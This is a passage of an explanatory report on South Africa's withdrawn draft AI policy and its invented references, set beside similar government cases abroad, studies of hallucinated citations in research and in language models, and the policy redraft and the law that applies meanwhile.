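These examples suggest that research had little influence on the proposals, though officials can learn from a paper without citing it well. The submissions may have mattered more. The draft is unusually specific about children, with proposals against predatory advertising and game-like features that encourage screen time, and its reference list includes a submission from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law. If those proposals came from that submission, they had a better basis than readers could tell from the draft.

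The false references most weaken the draft's claim to reflect African conditions, because the works that News24 and Article One reported as false were all about Africa. Rachel Adams partly attributes this to language models being trained on less African material, which makes them more likely to fill gaps with invented sources. Genuine research was available, but DCDT did not list the Global Index on Responsible AI, in which Adams's own centre had ranked South Africa first in Africa in 2024.

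She concluded that the draft had lost credibility, which comes from accurate evidence, but perhaps not legitimacy, which comes from a proper process and mandate. Cabinet's approval and the consultations still mattered. But credibility and legitimacy are difficult to separate here. DCDT had described its process as "evidence-based", as policy should be under national guidelines, so if nobody did part of the research, the process was faulty too.

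Mashinini asked DCDT to review the policy section by section and disclose how far the false sources had shaped it. Only DCDT's working files could show whether a chatbot's summary of a nonexistent article had influenced the text. It would be even more useful for DCDT to state the evidence for each proposal, including those that did not rely on the false references.

### A new draft, or existing law first

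Rachel Adams wanted DCDT to verify the sources, correct the text and republish it quickly rather than go "back to the drawing board". One reason was that the government was already negotiating with Amazon and Microsoft over large investments. She cited Nathan Ross-Adams's warning that every day without a framework strengthened the companies' position. explain.co.za's *Mzansi's draft AI policy is being reworked* (2026) also raised the concern that AI was in use without any guardrails.

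Both overstate what the country lost in April. General laws already applied to AI, and the draft would not have bound Amazon or Microsoft. A final policy could still have given government negotiators a common set of demands, but even on the original timetable it was several months away.

Others saw the delay as useful. DLA Piper wanted the government to revise the content as well as the references, and *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) made a similar case in December. Business Report was less hopeful, and predicted in May that "the underlying political economy of the policy is unlikely to change". A new draft could have accurate references and still give the same departments and companies the most influence.

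DLA Piper also advised the government to use existing laws and regulators where possible, and to add new requirements only where they were clear and enforceable. This is probably the best answer to the early complaints about cost and capacity. The Information Regulator already has staff, powers and experience with POPIA, while a new authority would need a statute and a budget before it could open a case.

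Existing law also covers more than the draft acknowledged. The Cybercrimes Act of 2020, for example, makes it an offence to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including a simulated one. A sexual deepfake of an identifiable person can therefore already lead to a prosecution. A fake recording of a politician admitting to a bribe is harder to deal with, because the victim would probably have to sue for defamation, and no single regulator is clearly responsible for getting it taken down quickly. It would help to give one body a clear mandate over synthetic media, as Mashinini suggested. She thought the government could do this without creating a new institution.

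## Other government documents with invented references, 2025 and 2026

Official reports with invented references had come to light in the United States, Australia and Canada before News24 examined South Africa's draft AI policy. Rest of World, a technology news site, lists the draft AI policy alongside four foreign cases. The table adds the Home Affairs white paper on immigration and a Canadian education plan.

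| Document | Authors | References reported false | Who found them | AI use admitted? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, United States, May 2025 | A presidential commission | At least 7 of about 520 | The news site NOTUS | No, the White House blamed "formatting issues" | The White House posted a corrected version within hours |
| Health staffing plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, May 2025 | Deloitte, a consulting firm | At least 4 | A local news site | Yes, for a few citations | Deloitte corrected the plan |
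| Welfare compliance review, Australia, July 2025 | Deloitte | More than a dozen items | Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher | Yes | Deloitte corrected the report, apologised and repaid part of the fee |
| Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador, August 2025 | Two professors, for the provincial government | At least 15 of about 450 | Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster | No, the minister denied it | The government took the plan offline |
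| Threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | The agency | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university | Yes | ENISA issued a revised version |
| Draft AI policy, South Africa, April 2026 | DCDT | 7 of 67 | Article One and News24 | Yes | The minister withdrew the draft, and DCDT suspended two officials |
| Immigration white paper, South Africa, April 2026 | Department of Home Affairs | 102 of 148 | News24 | The department acknowledged "apparent" hallucinations | The department withdrew the reference list, kept the paper and suspended two officials |

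The counts are not strictly comparable. The figure of 102 faulty references in the white paper comes from Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucinations* (2026). According to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026), some of these works cannot be found, while other entries have different faults. CISAC, a Stanford research centre, describes ENISA's references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous" in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, so some of the 26 may be bad links to real pages.

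No third South African department appears to have been caught citing invented references by early December 2026. Home Affairs hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it does not seem to have published the results.

### Staff, consultants and professors

A government can discipline only its own staff for a faulty report and can ask only consultants for a refund.

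Australia paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The finance department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The $290,000 that Rest of World gives as the refund is almost certainly the full price in US dollars, which is how Paoli (2025) used the figure in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the head of the employment department, which had commissioned the review, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In December the government was still reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers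 Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for its health staffing plan. Shepherd, a policy scholar at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who handed in work based on false evidence would be "up for reprimand at the very least". The two South African departments acted much as Shepherd predicted, suspending four officials between them. No suspensions or dismissals seem to have been made public in the cases outside South Africa.

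Responsibility is hardest to assign when several parties have handled the text. Two professors at Memorial University, Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, led the work on the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for Newfoundland's schools and universities that cost C$755,000. They said the errors must have arisen after they gave the document to the government, according to FIPA, a Canadian group that campaigns for freedom of information. The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, told VOCM (2025), a local radio station, that it was "preposterous" to think AI had generated the plan. That did not answer the narrower suspicion that someone had used AI on the references. The government that took office that autumn suggested the errors had started inside government after all, as the title of The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* indicates.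 (This Independent is a news site in Newfoundland, and the PCs are the Progressive Conservatives.)

One entry in the Accord cites *Schoolyard Games* as a 2008 film from Canada's National Film Board. Price (2025), in *Canada*, reports that the broadcaster CBC found the film does not exist. CBC traced the entry to a university style guide, which uses it as a made-up example of how to cite a film. A model could have learned the example from the guide, or a person could have pasted it in as a template and forgotten to replace it.

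### What Deloitte said went wrong

The Australian case has produced the most detailed public explanation of how false references get into an official report. Deloitte (2025) described two separate uses of AI in a September 2025 letter to the finance department, which later released the letter under freedom of information law. The first was analysing the computer code behind the welfare system with ChatGPT-based tools hosted on the employment department's own systems. Deloitte wrote that the employment department had agreed to this.

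The second use came at the end, when the team was preparing the report for publication. It used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for two jobs:

- It pasted in a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one.
- It pasted in its source list and draft citations, and asked the tool to "complete" and format them according to a style guide.

Reviewers then caught only some of the resulting errors. The published report cited two nonexistent books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Rudge told the Associated Press that one of the books, whose title was outside her field, was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. The quotation probably came from the first job.

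The word "complete" most likely caused the problem with the second job. If a draft citation has only a surname and a year, a model that does not look up the rest has to guess it. An author can therefore end up with invented references without asking for new sources.

This makes DCDT's account of its own false references more plausible. "Editing" the draft with ChatGPT could have included a similar request to tidy the bibliography. DCDT's officials said the department's false references came from a document translated from Spanish. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, said in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), that some authors had traced invented references to a translation tool. Neither parallel proves what happened in South Africa.

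Deloitte also had most of the safeguards that DCDT lacked. It had guidelines on generative AI, had trained everyone on the team to use it responsibly, and required them to check its output against the sources. False references still got through, so rules and staff training alone are unlikely to eliminate the problem in a government department.

The letter is still one party's version of events. In November 2025 the employment department rebuked Deloitte for claiming to have admitted its use of AI, and the firm corrected what it had told another department, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025).

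### Correction or withdrawal

Most of the documents were corrected rather than withdrawn. Rest of World describes South Africa's withdrawal of its draft AI policy as the first by any government because of AI hallucinations. The nearest precedent in the table is the Education Accord, which Newfoundland removed from its website but promised to put back once the errors were fixed.

The reports were corrected quickly, but not always completely. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that Deloitte's revised Australian report was published on 3 October 2025 and that the department replaced it with another corrected version four months later. CISAC writes that ENISA's revised version corrected "some links".

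In South Africa, Home Affairs kept its white paper although about 69% of the entries in its reference list were faulty, while DCDT withdrew its draft AI policy over faults in about 10%.

The Department of Home Affairs argued that the paper "continues to accurately reflect the government's position". That is true, but it would be true of any policy Cabinet had approved, however poor the evidence for it. The department's stronger argument was that the proposals came from work across departments and public consultation, and that someone had apparently added the reference list afterwards.

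The severity of the fault therefore does not explain why the departments chose differently. The stage each document had reached probably mattered more. Cabinet had adopted the white paper as policy but had only released the AI draft for comment, so withdrawing the draft did not reverse any decision. The subject mattered too, since invented references are especially embarrassing in a policy on AI.

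### Whether the false sources supported recommendations

Newfoundland's health staffing plan is a more serious case than the two South African documents, where the false references supported nothing in particular. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness in the plan, which was meant to guide ten years of hiring. The plan cited "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", which supposedly compared hiring health workers within the province with recruiting them abroad. CTV News reported that no journal ever published the article. The Independent first reported the false citations in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. Martha MacLeod, an emeritus nursing professor listed as a co-author of one of the cited articles, confirmed that it does not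 exist.

Deloitte acknowledged the wrong citations when the government asked it to check its work, Global News reported. But it said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm may have had other evidence that local recruitment was better value. However, the government had paid for an analysis of costs, and a missing study is a serious flaw in that analysis.

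Besides listing studies that do not exist, the American report drew wrong conclusions from real ones, according to Rest of World. The *Washington Post* also found the text "oaicite" in some of the web addresses in the references, which is often a sign that someone copied them from ChatGPT. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed the errors on formatting and did not address the "oaicite" text.

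In Australia, the employment department said the corrections did not change any recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing in an *Australian Financial Review* article reproduced by RealKM (2025) that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". This objection is to the code analysis, and it would apply even if every footnote were correct. To settle it, someone would have to repeat a sample of the analysis by hand. The Greens called the report shoddy but also cited its findings against the welfare system.

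Several of these authors, like DCDT, said that the substance was unaffected before anyone independent had checked it.

### How common invented references are in scholarly papers

Nobody appears to have audited government documents systematically, so the best figures come from academic publishing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from three conferences on computational linguistics, the field that produced language models. It found at least one suspect citation in 2.6% of papers in 2025, compared with 0.3% in 2024. The *Nature* feature included this result, but it does not describe science as a whole.

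Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 citations from 17,842 papers. They selected the citations that mentioned the field's main archive or a large preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) and searched databases for the titles. This left 2,950 papers with at least one citation that had no close match, which they checked by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last of the conferences, late in 2025, 3.7% of papers had them. They call their count a lower bound because they skipped citations to most other journals and stopped checking a paper after finding one invented reference. They also warn that an author may have copied a false entry from elsewhere, so a false reference does not prove that the author used AI.

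*Nature*'s own analysis covered more fields. Naddaf and Quill's team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to sample just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists checked by hand the 100 that the software ranked most suspicious, and 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Applying a rate of 65 in about 4,000 to the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications gives more than 110,000 with the same fault. The true figure is probably higher, because the team did not check the other roughly 3,900 by hand and smaller publishers have fewer resources for screening.

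Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted references instead of papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they tried to match 111 million references in four large collections of papers to real works. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method measures the overall problem well but cannot identify which references are false.

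The rate was highest in SSRN, a collection of working papers in the social sciences and law, where it reached 1.91% of references in August 2025. It was below 0.4% in the other three collections. Government policy documents draw heavily on the subjects SSRN covers. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse outside science, where fewer people check sources.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that did not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team counted 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action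 on more than 98% of these papers. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, objected that the team had used AI to help classify the references without giving enough detail about its methods.

The DCDT list was much worse than the average in any of these collections. But people hear about government documents only when someone finds a fault in them, so the cases in the table are weak evidence of how common the problem is in government.

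### How often current models invent references

In a later experiment, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. Overall, 55.4% of the answers were invented references. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

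Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were invented. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its answers. A common mistake was to name a real paper and its first author correctly but invent the co-authors.

These rates may be higher than those in ordinary use. Fifty of the passages were originally published with a false reference, so some may have had no obvious right answer. The models also had to supply complete details. The newest model in the test dated from May 2026. Other tests that year also found large differences between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models, and *GhostCite* (2026) found rates from 14% to 95% across thirteen.

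Switching on search, which should lower these rates, had no consistent effect in the *GhostCite* experiments. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for simpler systems. This is worrying for governments because an official might ask for a long report with many sources.

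Most of the systems Rao and colleagues tested were from 2025 or earlier, and a false web address is not the same as a false title, so these numbers do not establish that search cuts inventions from 35% to 5%. The researchers' more practical finding was that models can reduce dead links by checking them. They gave three models a small program that tests whether each address opens, and let them correct their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16% to 0.6%.

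### What governments have changed

Australia has changed its contracts the most. An agency that hires management consultants must now state in its request for quotes whether they may use AI. If they may, bidders have to explain which systems they would use, how, and with what controls. The contract then requires the consultant to use only agency-approved systems, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records, according to a notice from the Department of Finance. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when the department also reminded agencies in its *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) that banning AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The government also planned a clause making suppliers fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, the Oberon Review reported.

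These terms would have helped with the Deloitte report, though they might not have prevented the errors, since the firm's reviewers were already supposed to check AI output. If the department had approved only the code-analysis tools, using ChatGPT on the citations would have clearly breached the contract, and the records would have shown what went wrong. DCDT could have used such records when it tried to trace its own false references.

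The Australian finance department requires its staff to disclose AI content when it significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, or when readers could mistake it for human work, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The second condition matters for references because an official could reasonably think that tidying a bibliography with AI does not influence any decision, but readers would assume that a person had compiled it.

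Newfoundland moved more slowly. The Independent's *PCs 'not prioritizing' review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* reported that the new premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies. The office promised a strict review after the health plan's false citations also became public. The province's tender documents now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI, and allow the government to assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, with its own tools if necessary. Officials may therefore run an automated reference check, but they are not required to.

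In South Africa, Home Affairs promised to add "AI checks and declarations" to its internal approvals, while DCDT was working on its own rules for disclosing and verifying AI use. Home Affairs did not explain what the checks would involve. A program that estimates whether AI wrote a text would be of little use, because such programs make mistakes and an official may have used AI properly. Checking that each cited work exists would be far more useful.

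Publishers and research bodies already check for invented references. France's national research agency, the CNRS, gives its scientists a free tool, bibCheck, that looks for references to nonexistent or retracted works. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to a large AI conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check.

Someone still has to review the tools' results. In *Nature*'s analysis, 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications cited only real works. Government reports would probably cause more false alarms. On DCDT's list, a tool would probably have flagged many of the genuine submissions along with the invented articles, and an official would have had to tell them apart.

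## The redraft, from the new expert panel to December 2026

Malatsi recruited outside experts soon after he withdrew the draft. The CSIR, the state research council that employs one of them, says that expert was appointed on 1 May 2026. The minister announced the full panel in his budget speech on 12 May, ITWeb reported. By early December, neither the panel's advice nor a new text had been made public.

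### The seven members

| Member | Position | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) and head of its MIND Institute | Machine learning and robotics |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria; co-founder of Lelapa AI, a South African AI company | Data science |
| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation; University of Cape Town | Digital policy |
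| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans | Competition law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | Planning |
| Jabu Mtsweni | CSIR | Cybersecurity |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate, Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyber law |

Rosman said Malatsi had contacted all seven personally, according to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026). The choice of people was well received, as that headline suggests. Much of the other praise came from members' own employers. Mtsweni said he was honoured to serve "as a CSIR ambassador". That is an odd description of a seat on an independent panel, especially as the withdrawn draft would have put the CSIR on its proposed National AI Regulatory Forum.

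The members know a great deal about computing and technology law. Judging by their jobs, none comes from health care, schools or farming, although the first draft named health, education and agriculture as its critical sectors. The panel also has no trade unionist. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, Rosman called for a process that draws on industry, civil society and labour as well as researchers and lawyers. Seven people cannot represent all of these groups, so including them depends on whom else the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies consults.

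MyBroadband also reported that the MIND Institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025. Such grants are common and are no reason to exclude Rosman, but Google sells cloud services in South Africa and the policy could affect that business. It would be sensible for all seven to publish their interests.

### Who writes the new text

DCDT writes it, and the panel advises. Some early reports blurred this, including one that had the panel driving the policy's development. Mzekandaba listed the panel's five tasks:

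- Assess the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence against international practice and a "framing document" from DCDT.
- Identify sections that DCDT should revise, expand or remove, with reasons.
- Recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
- Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
- Review the finished policy and an accompanying discussion document, and report whether they reflect the panel's advice and whether serious concerns remain.

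The framing document sets out the government's priorities, legal principles and policy direction for the review, so DCDT supplies part of the standard by which the panel judges DCDT's work. This is normal for a government policy, since elected ministers should choose its aims. But it leaves panel members less room to challenge the policy's aims than to challenge its evidence.

Replacing the false references is the easiest of the five tasks, and a good librarian could do most of it. The final review matters much more because it lets outsiders object before the text goes to Cabinet, though the minister can ignore their objections. Rosman told MyBroadband in June that, under the terms of reference, "they are not obligated to do everything we say", and he was not yet sure how much influence the panel would have.

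None of the five tasks involves publishing anything. If DCDT keeps the final opinion to itself, readers of the new draft will not know whether the experts supported it. Readers could request the opinion under the Promotion of Access to Information Act, but the Act lets a department withhold advice obtained to formulate a policy. DCDT could avoid this problem by publishing the opinion with the draft.

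### How the deadlines moved

When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he gave no date for a new one, as a legal commentary on Mondaq noted. The table shows the targets before and after the withdrawal.

| When | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First draft out for comment in March; final policy in 2026/27 | Baker McKenzie |
| April 2026 | Final policy by March 2027; sector strategies and regulations afterwards | Michalsons |
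| April 2026 | All remaining measures in 2027/28; a full review every three years | Fasken |
| May 2026 | New draft to Cabinet by November; public comment from January 2027; final policy by the end of March 2027 | Mzekandaba |
| September 2026 | New draft before Cabinet by the end of March 2027 | Schutters |
| October 2026 | Team's deadline of 30 November; Cabinet by March 2027; public comment only after that | van Rooyen |

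The biggest change was to the target for the end of the financial year. In May the target was a finished policy, but by September it was getting a draft to Cabinet, with the whole public consultation still to come.

The October reports also differ slightly from each other. Van Rooyen gives March 2027 as the deadline for the draft to go before Cabinet, while Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, gives it as the earliest date that Cabinet is due to approve the draft for comment. According to both, the public will not see the draft until Cabinet has approved it.

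On 23 November, Mzekandaba (2026) wrote in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* that DCDT still aimed to finalise the policy in 2026/27. The article links to the May report for this, so it is probably the old target. The policy cannot be finalised in 2026/27 if the October schedule holds.

March may be optimistic too. In October 2025, Schutters (2025) reported in *SA's AI policy refuses to take the human out of the machine* that the first draft had been through the Cabinet clusters and was waiting for Cabinet approval, which came more than five months later. If the new text was ready on 30 November and took as long, Cabinet would approve it in May. DCDT does not appear to have announced whether the team met its November deadline.

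### The steps still to come

The October schedule leaves a fairly long list of work:

1. The panel gives its final opinion, if it has not already done so.
2. DCDT takes the text through the clusters and probably a new impact assessment, since the old certificate covered a different document.
3. Cabinet decides whether to release the draft for comment.
4. DCDT publishes it in the Gazette and the public responds.
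5. DCDT revises the text and returns to Cabinet for adoption.
6. Departments write sector strategies and regulations, and Parliament considers bills for anything that needs a statute.

In 2026 the first draft appeared 16 days after Cabinet approved it, and the public had two months to comment. At the same pace, approval in late March 2027 would mean a consultation from mid-April to mid-June. A final policy could follow late in 2027 if DCDT handled the comments quickly, but more than a year passed between the 2024 framework and the text that was waiting for Cabinet in October 2025.

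The slower schedule may be no worse, because the May timetable left almost no time to consider the public's comments. The problem is that the redrafting happens in private. DCDT could shorten the wait by publishing the discussion document early, though it would probably need Cabinet's agreement.

### What is known about the new text

Parliament could not find out much either. Officials working on the redraft told the portfolio committee that they had no mandate to brief it, TechCentral reported on 24 November. A minister normally decides what to disclose about a document that Cabinet has not yet considered, so their caution was not unusual. But in February officials had described the first draft to the same committee a month before Cabinet approved it, and a progress report would not have required them to reveal the text. The committee could still invite Malatsi to report on progress himself.

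The available hints about the redraft are general. SAnews reported in June that Cabinet wanted the rework to set "national standards on the ethical use of AI". Rosman told Wits University that the policy must protect people from real harm, support innovation and build the country's own capability. He saw a major risk that South Africans would become "only consumers of AI systems that are built elsewhere". The first draft said something similar about foreign technology, so the new one will probably cover the subject too. Rosman also told MyBroadband that he wanted advice based on core principles, which would not go out of date as quickly as a description of current technology.

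Digital sovereignty was a major theme at the GovTech conference in September, where Malatsi discussed the redraft. Schutters wrote that speakers defined the term in many ways. The first draft had not settled on a definition either.

The State Security Agency, the country's civilian intelligence service, may have some part in the redraft, but the only evidence is that iAfrica tagged Whitehead's October report with the agency's name. If the agency is involved, the passages to check first in the new text are those on the proposed Monitoring Centre and its "complete security and activity view".

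### The President's separate action plan

In November President Ramaphosa gave his government 90 days to produce a national AI action plan, after visiting Silicon Valley with a delegation of about 300. Mzekandaba lists the plan's four priorities as better public services, investment in computing infrastructure, local AI capabilities, and preparation for risks such as cyberattacks and job losses. It will draw on contributions including a ten-point plan from the technology investor Andile Ngcaba. Ramaphosa intends to present its main elements in his State of the Nation Address in February 2027.

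Mzekandaba found it unclear how the plan would fit with the AI policy. The plan should come out at least a month before Cabinet approves the redraft, and the public may not be able to comment on the redraft until April or later. Ramaphosa wants South Africa to export computing services. If the plan commits the state to that, it will settle much of the infrastructure question before DCDT consults the public on it.

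A small team led by the Presidency will run the work, with "the authority to coordinate action across government". This covers much of the job the first draft gave to a National AI Commission. If the team works well, DCDT will find it harder to justify the Commission, which might suit critics who wanted fewer institutions. The plan also moves some of the initiative from a DA minister's department to an ANC President's office, although both parties sit in the Cabinet that must approve the policy.

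### The law that applies in the meantime

South Africa has no AI-specific statute. Michalsons had told clients to expect draft rules on unacceptable uses by late 2026, but these depended on the withdrawn draft. Until something replaces it, people harmed by AI must rely on general law.

POPIA comes closest to a rule about AI. Under section 71, an organisation may not subject someone to a decision with legal or other substantial effects if the decision rests solely on automated processing that profiles them. The profile can concern their creditworthiness, health, work performance, reliability, location or conduct. The ban does not apply to decisions made under a law or code of conduct that protects people's interests. It also does not apply to decisions connected with a contract if the organisation has given the person what they asked for or has taken suitable steps to protect them. Those steps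 must include giving the person a chance to respond to the decision and enough information about its underlying logic to do so.

In the earlier example, the bank refused the shopkeeper Naledi a loan, so it must let her respond and must explain how the scoring works. If it does neither, she can complain to the Information Regulator, which can order the bank to comply and can fine organisations up to R10 million for offences under the Act.

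The word "solely" is the section's main weakness. If a loan officer looks at the score and agrees with it, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and the Act does not specify how carefully the officer must review the score. The section also does not cover AI that produces text, images or advice without profiling anyone.

Other laws fill some of the gaps:

- The National Credit Act entitles a rejected applicant to the main reason in writing. It also forbids lenders to base scoring models on race, sex or other constitutional grounds of unfair discrimination, but it is less clear about substitutes such as a postcode.
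- Financial rules from 2017 cover automated advice. A firm that offers it needs staff who understand the algorithm and must monitor what it recommends.
- The Consumer Protection Act prohibits misleading claims about goods and services, whether a salesperson or a chatbot makes them.
- Under the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, a business is presumed to be bound by contracts that its software makes, even if nobody reviewed them. A shop whose AI agent agrees to a bad price may have to honour it.
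- The Competition Act bans price-fixing between rivals, including through shared software. It is harder to apply if each firm's program learns to match the others without any agreement.
- Software for diagnosis can count as a medical device, which brings it under the health products regulator.
- The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act gives people a right to written reasons for government decisions that harm their rights, so "the computer decided" is not a sufficient answer.

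Professional rules apply too. In January 2025, more than a year before the Gazette published the draft policy with its invented references, a High Court judge in Pietermaritzburg referred lawyers to their regulator after their papers cited cases that did not exist.

These laws cover more than the phrase "policy vacuum" suggests, but most of them work only after someone is harmed, notices and complains, and applicants often do not know that software made the decision. The interim guidance that the lawyer Lucien Pierce wanted from regulators would help. For example, the Information Regulator could explain what kind of human review takes a decision outside section 71.

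### The proposal for an AI Act

Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that MPs also considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the session where officials declined to brief them. Such an Act would go well beyond the withdrawn draft, which mostly treated legislation as an option for some sectors.

Nokuthula Olorunju, a legal scholar at the University of Cape Town, has made a fuller case for binding rules. In a doctoral thesis described in ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026), Olorunju argues that the country must replace its "wait-and-see" approach with a binding framework based on the Constitution. In *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* (2026), Olorunju says that waiting has left people exposed to bias, deepfakes and data theft. Olorunju also asks whether existing regulators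 and constitutional bodies can get the capacity to oversee AI in their own sectors, which would allow binding rules without a new regulator.

The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, seems open to regulation, but she may not support this proposal. *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that in July she told a symposium held by the technology groups Naspers and Prosus that good governance was a strategic advantage and not a constraint on innovation. An Act is hard to amend, so an adaptive one would have to state the main duties and leave technical details to regulations.

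The best argument for an Act is that it could impose duties before harm occurs, which a policy could set out but not enforce. An Act could require bias tests for high-risk systems, make organisations tell people when software has decided something about them, and give existing regulators the power to inspect models.

The main argument against starting on a bill now is that the government has not decided what it wants. A bill would have to settle which systems count as high-risk and who supervises them, and the policy's first draft left both questions open. MPs might also copy the European Union's law without knowing what it costs to apply. Waiting for the final policy would give them better material, if that policy makes the choices the first draft avoided.

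The committee could introduce a bill itself, with the Assembly's permission, instead of waiting for Malatsi. That would not guarantee a quick result. POPIA became law in 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply. A short bill that gave people notice of automated decisions and clarified the word "solely" in section 71 would be easier to pass than a full AI Act, and the committee could begin it before the redraft reaches Cabinet.
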